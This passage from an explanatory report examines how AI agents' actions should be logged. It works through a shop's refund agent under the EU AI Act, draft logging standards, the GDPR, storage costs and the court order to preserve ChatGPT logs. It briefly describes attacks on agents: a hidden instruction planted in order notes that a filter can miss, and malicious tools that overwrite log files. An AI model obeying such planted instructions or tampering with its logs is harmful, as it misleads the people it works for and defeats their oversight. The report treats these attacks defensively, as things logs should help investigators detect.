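| Status in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry |
| Latest known status | Still a final draft in mid-November 2026 | Still in development in October 2026, after the enquiry |
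| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

A provider will need both, because the European draft makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 compulsory for anyone who claims to follow it.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, does not show that ISO/IEC 24970 has been published, although its title includes "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which looks like the name of a published standard. The title was the same in June, when the standard was certainly unfinished, and the page still describes the German version as a final draft.

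ISS, the Serbian standards body, listed 27 July 2026 as the end of the enquiry on prEN 18229-1. If CEN keeps to its publication date, providers will have about six months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission must complete its review in the same period. Given the missed deadlines, a provider with a system due in December 2027 would be unwise to wait for the final text.

### What the drafts contain

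CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a public preview of the 2025 draft, groups the triggers for log entries into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. VDE's summary of the draft lists the information to record, such as error codes, retries, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

The draft includes a sample data structure that companies may adapt, but it doesn't require a fixed format. The original plan was more prescriptive. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal based on a 2022 version of the Act, called for machine-readable log formats and suggested an open-source software library to go with them. It argued that more automation could reduce costs for small firms. Without a common format, two providers can both follow the standard and still produce logs that a regulator has to convert before comparing. But a flexible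 standard can cover a medical scanner as well as an agent.

Storage is also largely up to the provider. VDE mentions secure storage, backups and rules on who may read, write or delete entries, but not tamper evidence. The draft allows the logging software to be part of the AI system or only connected to it, though the second arrangement is safer when the system is an agent.

CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, also available as a public preview, focuses more on the purpose of logs. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This differs from the traceability a shop needs to find out who requested a refund.

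Providers have to decide how much traceability their system needs, based on the harm it could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, they have to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months. They also have to keep reassessing which events to log, which makes sense for agents because developers can't predict every way an agent will use its tools.

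### Is the refund agent high-risk?

P isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act if all it does is issue refunds. It isn't part of a regulated product, and refunds don't appear in Annex III, whose eight areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, explains that the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Requiring Alice to approve every refund wouldn't change the classification, because human involvement doesn't affect it.

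The answer could change if the shop connected P to other agents. For example, R might also decide which customers may pay in instalments, based partly on a refund history that P compiles. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The draft guidelines treat linked systems, explicitly including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. P would then be part of a high-risk system even though its own task hadn't changed much.

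The shop can't avoid this by splitting the work among more agents. It should therefore record which agents use P's output, or it may not notice when P becomes part of a high-risk system.

### Which events would count?

Suppose the instalment system is high-risk and P's work is part of it. The triggers in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 could then produce entries like these:

| Trigger | Example |
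|---|---|
| User request | Alice asks R to refund 40 euros for order 1042 |
| Outcome of the request | R tells Alice that the refund went through |
| Software error | The call to issue_refund times out |
| Outlier input | R asks P to refund 400 euros on a 40-euro order |
| Potential attack | The order notes contain a hidden instruction |
| Model drift | P's credit-related summaries become less accurate over several months |
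| Human oversight | Alice stops the refund before P sends it |

Some of these triggers fire only if the software detects a problem. If the shop's filter doesn't detect the hidden instruction, the attack trigger won't fire, and the shop would have to rely on the entries its system makes for every request. A log that records only anomalies would therefore be least useful in the cases that are hardest to investigate.

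The European draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances. The definition also covers an expected change that doesn't happen. If the payment server never replied to P, the missing reply would be an event. Recording it would help an investigator distinguish a lost refund from one that P never attempted.

### Must each tool call be kept?

Neither Article 12 nor the list of triggers mentions tool calls. A call to issue_refund is clearly an event under the European definition, but the provider only has to log events that meet criteria it has set in advance. The provider could argue that logging Alice's request and R's final reply is enough.

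That argument would be weak for any call with consequences. If P refunded 400 euros and R reported 40, a log of only the request and the reply would misrepresent how the system had functioned. The provider could more easily justify omitting a routine lookup, such as P checking the date of an order, but if the lookup returned a hidden instruction, the provider would have discarded the evidence of the attack. The safest approach is to log every call an agent makes and vary how long the content is kept.

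A wrong refund would probably matter little under the European draft, which defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights and counts damage to property only when it can lead to one of those. Denying someone credit because of their ethnicity would qualify far more clearly than overpaying a customer by 360 euros. A provider that followed the standard closely might therefore log credit decisions in much more detail than payments. Tax and accounting rules generally require a shop to keep a record of the payment itself for several years, but that record doesn't have to include P's prompt or tool call.

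### Must the agent be named?

Article 12 doesn't require it. The component identifiers in ISO/IEC 24970 could include "refund-p", and without such identifiers a provider would have trouble tracing a fault in a system of several agents. But the identifier is only a label, like the agent ID in an OpenTelemetry trace. VDE's summary of the standard doesn't mention recording the credential P used or the person who delegated authority to P, so the shop would have to add both.

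A separate rule, Article 50(1), covers what people must be told. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive AI tools have had to make clear that users are dealing with AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk. If a customer asked for the refund in a chat with R, it would be enough for R to say "You are talking to an AI assistant", without giving its own identifier or mentioning P. Because the rule protects people rather than other companies' servers, it doesn't require P to identify itself to the payment server.

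### New York and Illinois

Some US states regulate the developers of the most powerful models rather than particular uses of AI, and rely on incident reports or audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It doesn't list events that agents must log.

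A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have made OpenAI report to the Australian government sooner, if the rule had applied to that kind of incident, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the access.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can ask for evidence that a developer follows its own safety plan, and a developer without usable logs will struggle to provide it. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, but an audit duty doesn't specify what to log, so two auditors may accept very different records. Unlike an incident report, an audit can also uncover a weakness, such as agents sharing one credential, before anything goes wrong.

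The EU requires a small company with a high-risk hiring agent to keep logs even if it has never trained a model. New York's law would apply instead to the developer of the underlying model. The EU also has rules for model developers, but Article 12 isn't one of them, so a developer doesn't have to log the agent's actions just because the agent runs on its model.

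## How much should be logged, given privacy and cost?

The EU AI Act lets providers decide how much detail to log, and its logging rules don't cover most agents, including P. The shop therefore has to choose how much detail to record about each refund. More detail lets an investigator answer more questions, but it takes more storage and exposes more of Alice's and the customer's data.

### Four levels of detail

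Suppose again that the customer receives 400 euros instead of 40. Each level in this table includes the ones above it:

| Level | What the harness records | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action names | issue_refund, the time, success or failure | P issued one refund and the call succeeded | How much P requested |
| Arguments and results | Order 1042, 400 euros, "refund accepted" | P requested the wrong amount | Where the figure came from |
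| Full context | Alice's request, R's handover, the order notes | Whether Alice, R, P or a hidden instruction introduced the figure | How P arrived at its decision |
| Reasoning text | P's written explanation | How P justified the figure | Whether the explanation is true |

Even the lowest level of logging should include the outcome of each call. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) found that 40 of the 3,548 file-edit requests a coding agent made in 45 real sessions never succeeded. In a log that recorded only the start of each call, those edits would appear to have been made.

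Logging at a higher level doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find what they need. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve any refund above 100 euros. To check this, an auditor needs the harness to have recorded both the amount and the approval, even if the log includes pages of P's reasoning.

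*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that logging tools often record operations in detail but permissions less completely. It suggests removing one type of record at a time to see which ones an analysis needs. The shop could stage 20 faulty refunds with known causes, hide the order notes from an investigator, and count how many causes the investigator still finds. The paper describes such tests as future work, so the shop has no proven minimum set of records to copy.

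Ezell and colleagues match types of record to types of cause. The model's reasoning and actions can help reveal faults in the system's design, problems in the agent's surroundings and mistakes by the agent. The user's prompt and the web pages the agent reads mainly help reveal problems in its surroundings. If the shop leaves these out of its logs for privacy, it will struggle to detect an ambiguous request or a hidden instruction.

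Details left out of a log are difficult to recover later. *Auditable Agents* describes a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part. The method is too inaccurate to replace a log. When the researchers removed all agent names from the output, it attributed less than a quarter of the text correctly, while the alternatives managed at most about 4 per cent.

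### What storage costs

The way a harness stores its history affects the size of a log far more than the choice of level. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 4 kB of text. The harness can store each step once, or it can store the whole history with every model call:

```text
each step once:         200 × 4 kB = 0.8 MB
whole history per call: (1 + 2 + ... + 200) × 4 kB
                        = 20,100 × 4 kB = 80.4 MB
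```

The second method takes about 100 times as much space for a run of 200 steps. The ratio for n steps is (n + 1)/2, so it would be about 10 for 20 steps and 500 for 1,000.

The figure of 4 kB is realistic. Khan and K S's raw transcripts took up 76.1 MB for 20,577 tool executions, or about 3.7 kB each. The ledger they built, which keeps the type, time and outcome of each event but none of the content, took up 15.2 MB, or about 0.7 kB per execution. These figures come from one developer using one product, and agents that read long documents or take screenshots would need much more space.

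The next table applies these sizes to a million runs of 200 steps each. It assumes that plain storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte per month and that a searchable logging service charges 50 cents for each gigabyte it takes in. These are round figures, close to what large cloud providers charged in 2025.

| Method | One run | A million runs | Plain storage, per month | Logging service, one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
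| Events without content | 0.15 MB | 0.15 TB | $3 | $75 |
| Each step once | 0.8 MB | 0.8 TB | $16 | $400 |
| Whole history per call | 80.4 MB | 80.4 TB | $1,608 | $40,200 |

Running the agents costs far more than storing their logs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, a million runs would cost $1.84 million. Storing every step once in a logging service would add about 0.02 per cent to that, and storing the whole history again at each step would add about 2 per cent. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave content out of the logs, provided that the harness doesn't store it repeatedly.

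Logging also takes little time. *Auditable Agents* reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of it. Over 200 tool calls, that adds up to about 1.7 seconds, while a single model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

Large logs can still cause practical problems. OpenTelemetry warns that a long conversation may exceed the limits of the system that receives it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of OpenTelemetry's rules, adds that sending large amounts of data may slow an application.

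### Deduplication, sampling and tiers

Deduplication means storing each message once and referring to it wherever it appears again. Recording each model call as "the previous history plus these new messages" takes less space than identifying every message in the call by a 32-byte hash. The lists of hashes would repeat the history, and for 200 calls they would take up 0.64 MB, nearly as much as the messages themselves. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, it has to store the summary as a new item, or an investigator will misjudge what was in the model's context.

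Sampling means keeping only some runs. If the shop keeps a random 1 per cent of a million runs, it has 10,000, enough to measure common problems. It could estimate a failure rate of 5 per cent to within about 0.4 percentage points. But if only 50 of the million runs contain a wrong refund, there is a 61 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them. And if a customer complains about a particular refund, there is a 99 per cent chance that the shop has no record of it.

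Two services that sample independently lose even more. If R's and P's harnesses each keep a random 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of refunds will have records from both. The services can avoid this by deciding once whether to keep a refund's records and passing that decision on with the trace number.

The shop could also wait until each run ends to decide whether to keep it, and keep every run with an error, a refused request or a large payment. This catches rare events that a rule can recognise. But a successful refund of 400 euros might not trigger any rule, and the complaint could arrive weeks after the system had discarded the run. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that condensing long transcripts before analysis can remove a decisive passage that nobody can recover later. It is safer to record the action, arguments and outcome of every call and to sample only the bulky content.

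Tiered storage moves older logs to cheaper, slower systems. The shop could keep a month of logs ready to search and move the rest to an archive. The tiers should depend on age or risk rather than file size, because a size limit would remove the longest runs first. In Khan and K S's data, six of the 45 transcripts contained 48 per cent of all the text.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation needs more time or the work is riskier, such as when agents make purchases from users' accounts. Their example in 2025 was Anthropic, which stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Thirty days would have been too short for several of the 2026 intrusions, because the agents' operators took longer than that to discover them.

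### Whose data is in the log?

The log of one refund may contain data about people who never used the agent. Alice knows that she is talking to R, but the customer may not know that an agent has read the order notes, which could include an address or an illness that explains a late return. Alice's employer could also use the log to monitor how she does her job.

Logs can also contain passwords and keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were prompts written by a person. The other 1,282 were the agent's messages and tool arguments, because agents repeat secrets and pass them into commands. A user who pastes a password once may have to search for it in dozens of places.

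Before storing events, their software keeps only the fields on an approved list, then replaces anything that looks like a credential with a placeholder. The same search found no credentials in the ledger, but it detects only certain formats and could miss a password in an ordinary sentence. The approved list is probably the stronger protection, since it excludes messages altogether.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends selective logging and controlled access. It notes that most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. If the tool can also read that file, an attacker can steal more information from a detailed log.

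### The conflict with the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs that contain personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. Three of its rules conflict with the wish for a complete and permanent record:

- **Data minimisation.** The shop may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. "It might be useful one day" is too vague, but investigating wrong refunds is a specific purpose.
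- **Storage limitation.** The shop may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires.
- **Erasure.** A customer can ask the shop to delete their data, and the shop normally has a month to respond.

The shop can refuse an erasure request if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. Tax rules may require this for the payment, and the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The shop can also refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, which would cover the log of a disputed refund. It would have a much harder time justifying keeping P's full context for a million refunds that nobody has questioned.

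*Auditable Agents* treats privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence, not as part of what makes a system auditable. Under its definition, a log could be excellent evidence and still contain data the shop had no right to keep.

Tamper-evident logs make erasure harder. If a shop deletes a record from a hash chain, it can keep the record's hash so that the later hashes still match. But someone with that hash could recover the contents by hashing guesses until one matches. If the only unknown is an amount up to 1,000 euros, a computer can test all 100,000 possible values in cents in under a second. The shop should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

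### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A US lawsuit showed that a court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers in the case wanted ChatGPT's outputs so that experts could study how it used news content and how often it attributed false statements to the publishers. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so possible evidence was disappearing during the case.

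On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called this very worrying, because it included supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists who was affected:

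| Service | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without a zero data retention agreement | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI never stored the data |

If P had run on OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, the shop could have deleted its own log of a refund at the customer's request, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy of the same order notes. The GDPR's exception for legal duties applies to duties under EU or member-state law, so it doesn't clearly cover an American court order. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

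OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. An order of 9 October confirmed this with some exceptions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Later that month, OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but would still store some other data from April to September because the publishers continued to demand it.

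The publishers then won access to a sample. OpenAI had itself proposed handing over 20 million anonymised logs, but it later asked to search the sample and hand over only some of the conversations (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) puts OpenAI's total at tens of billions of logs, so the sample is a small fraction of 1 per cent.

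In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November they were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The case is a strong argument for collecting less data, since a court can't order a company to preserve what it never recorded. But zero data retention leaves the provider with no records to investigate after an incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting which customers can have zero retention, which could reduce misuse.

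### What each safeguard costs an investigator

The shop can protect people without abandoning detailed logs, but each method makes some investigations harder:

| Safeguard | What it protects | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, passwords and other details that the software removes | Anything it removes by mistake, such as a hidden instruction |
| Pseudonyms | The link between a record and a named person | Direct contact with that person, unless someone can reverse the code |
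| Encryption with later key deletion | All content, once the key is gone | The content, though not the fact that an event occurred |
| Restricted access | Content, from most staff and outsiders | Time, and independence from whoever grants access |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations | The ability to examine a particular refund |

Redacting logs before storage is the safest option for users because there is no original to leak, but it can't be undone. Numbered placeholders reduce the loss of information. If "password 3" appears in both the order notes and a tool call, an investigator can see that the agent copied the password without learning what it was. For incidents, Ezell and colleagues instead suggest keeping the complete log and publishing only a redacted version in the report.

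Pseudonyms replace a name with a code. If the customer is "C-5581" in every record, an investigator can find repeated refunds to the same person. The data is still personal under the GDPR as long as someone can reverse the code. The text may also identify the customer, for example if the notes mention an unusual job in a small town. And if several companies shared the code, they could use it to track the customer, much as they could with a permanent agent identifier.

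Encryption with later key deletion reconciles erasure with a hash chain. The shop encrypts each order's content with its own key, k, and hashes the encrypted version:

```text
c_i = encrypt(k, r_i)
h_i = H(h_(i-1), c_i)
```

To erase the content, the shop deletes k, every backup of k, and any copy of the text elsewhere. The encrypted data stays where it is, so every hash still matches. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 MB. One key per customer would make erasure simpler, but a message that mentions two customers would then be hard to assign. Whether a regulator accepts key deletion as erasure may depend on whether anyone could still decrypt the data.

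Restricting access to logs keeps the evidence intact. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data it preserved for the lawsuit. Outsiders have to trust such promises, and users may dispute them. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The shop should log who opens a customer's record and why.

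In aggregate analysis, a program reads the logs and returns only totals. Khan and K S used this method to publish counts of credentials without printing the credentials themselves. Totals can show that wrong refunds doubled after an update, but not why order 1042 went wrong. Analysts also have to decide what to count before the log content is deleted.

A reasonable schedule for the shop would combine several of these methods:

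| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Action, time, outcome, order number, amount, approval, credential used | As long as the payment records, with a pseudonym for the customer |
| Messages, order notes, full results and any reasoning text, encrypted with a key for each order | Six months |
| Everything connected with an open complaint or investigation | Until it is settled |

Keeping logs for six months allows for problems that are discovered late. But if few customers complain that late, the shop should shorten the period, because the GDPR requires it to justify how long it keeps personal data.

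### Published transcripts and leaked test questions

Evaluators who simulate their users have little personal data to protect, but the transcripts they publish can leak test questions into training data. A transcript of a successful run is more damaging than a leaked question because it shows every step of the solution.

Many transcripts are already public. Wang and colleagues list collections from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and OSWorld-Verified, which tests them on using a computer. Researchers can use these transcripts to study failures, but anyone who trains a model on them has to exclude those tasks when testing it.

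An evaluator can limit the leak by dividing the tasks at random into two halves and publishing transcripts for only one. Outsiders can check the grading on the published half, and a later gap in scores between the halves indicates a leak. If each half has 200 tasks and a model scores 80 per cent on the published half and 70 per cent on the private one, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A leak that raised scores by only 3 points would be too small to detect this way.

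Evaluators can also add a unique marker to each transcript so that developers can find the transcript and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers filter for the marker and nobody copies the text without it. Evaluators can instead withhold the transcripts until they retire the test. If they publish a hash of the transcripts with the score, readers can later confirm that nobody changed the transcripts in the meantime, but until then readers have to take the score on trust.
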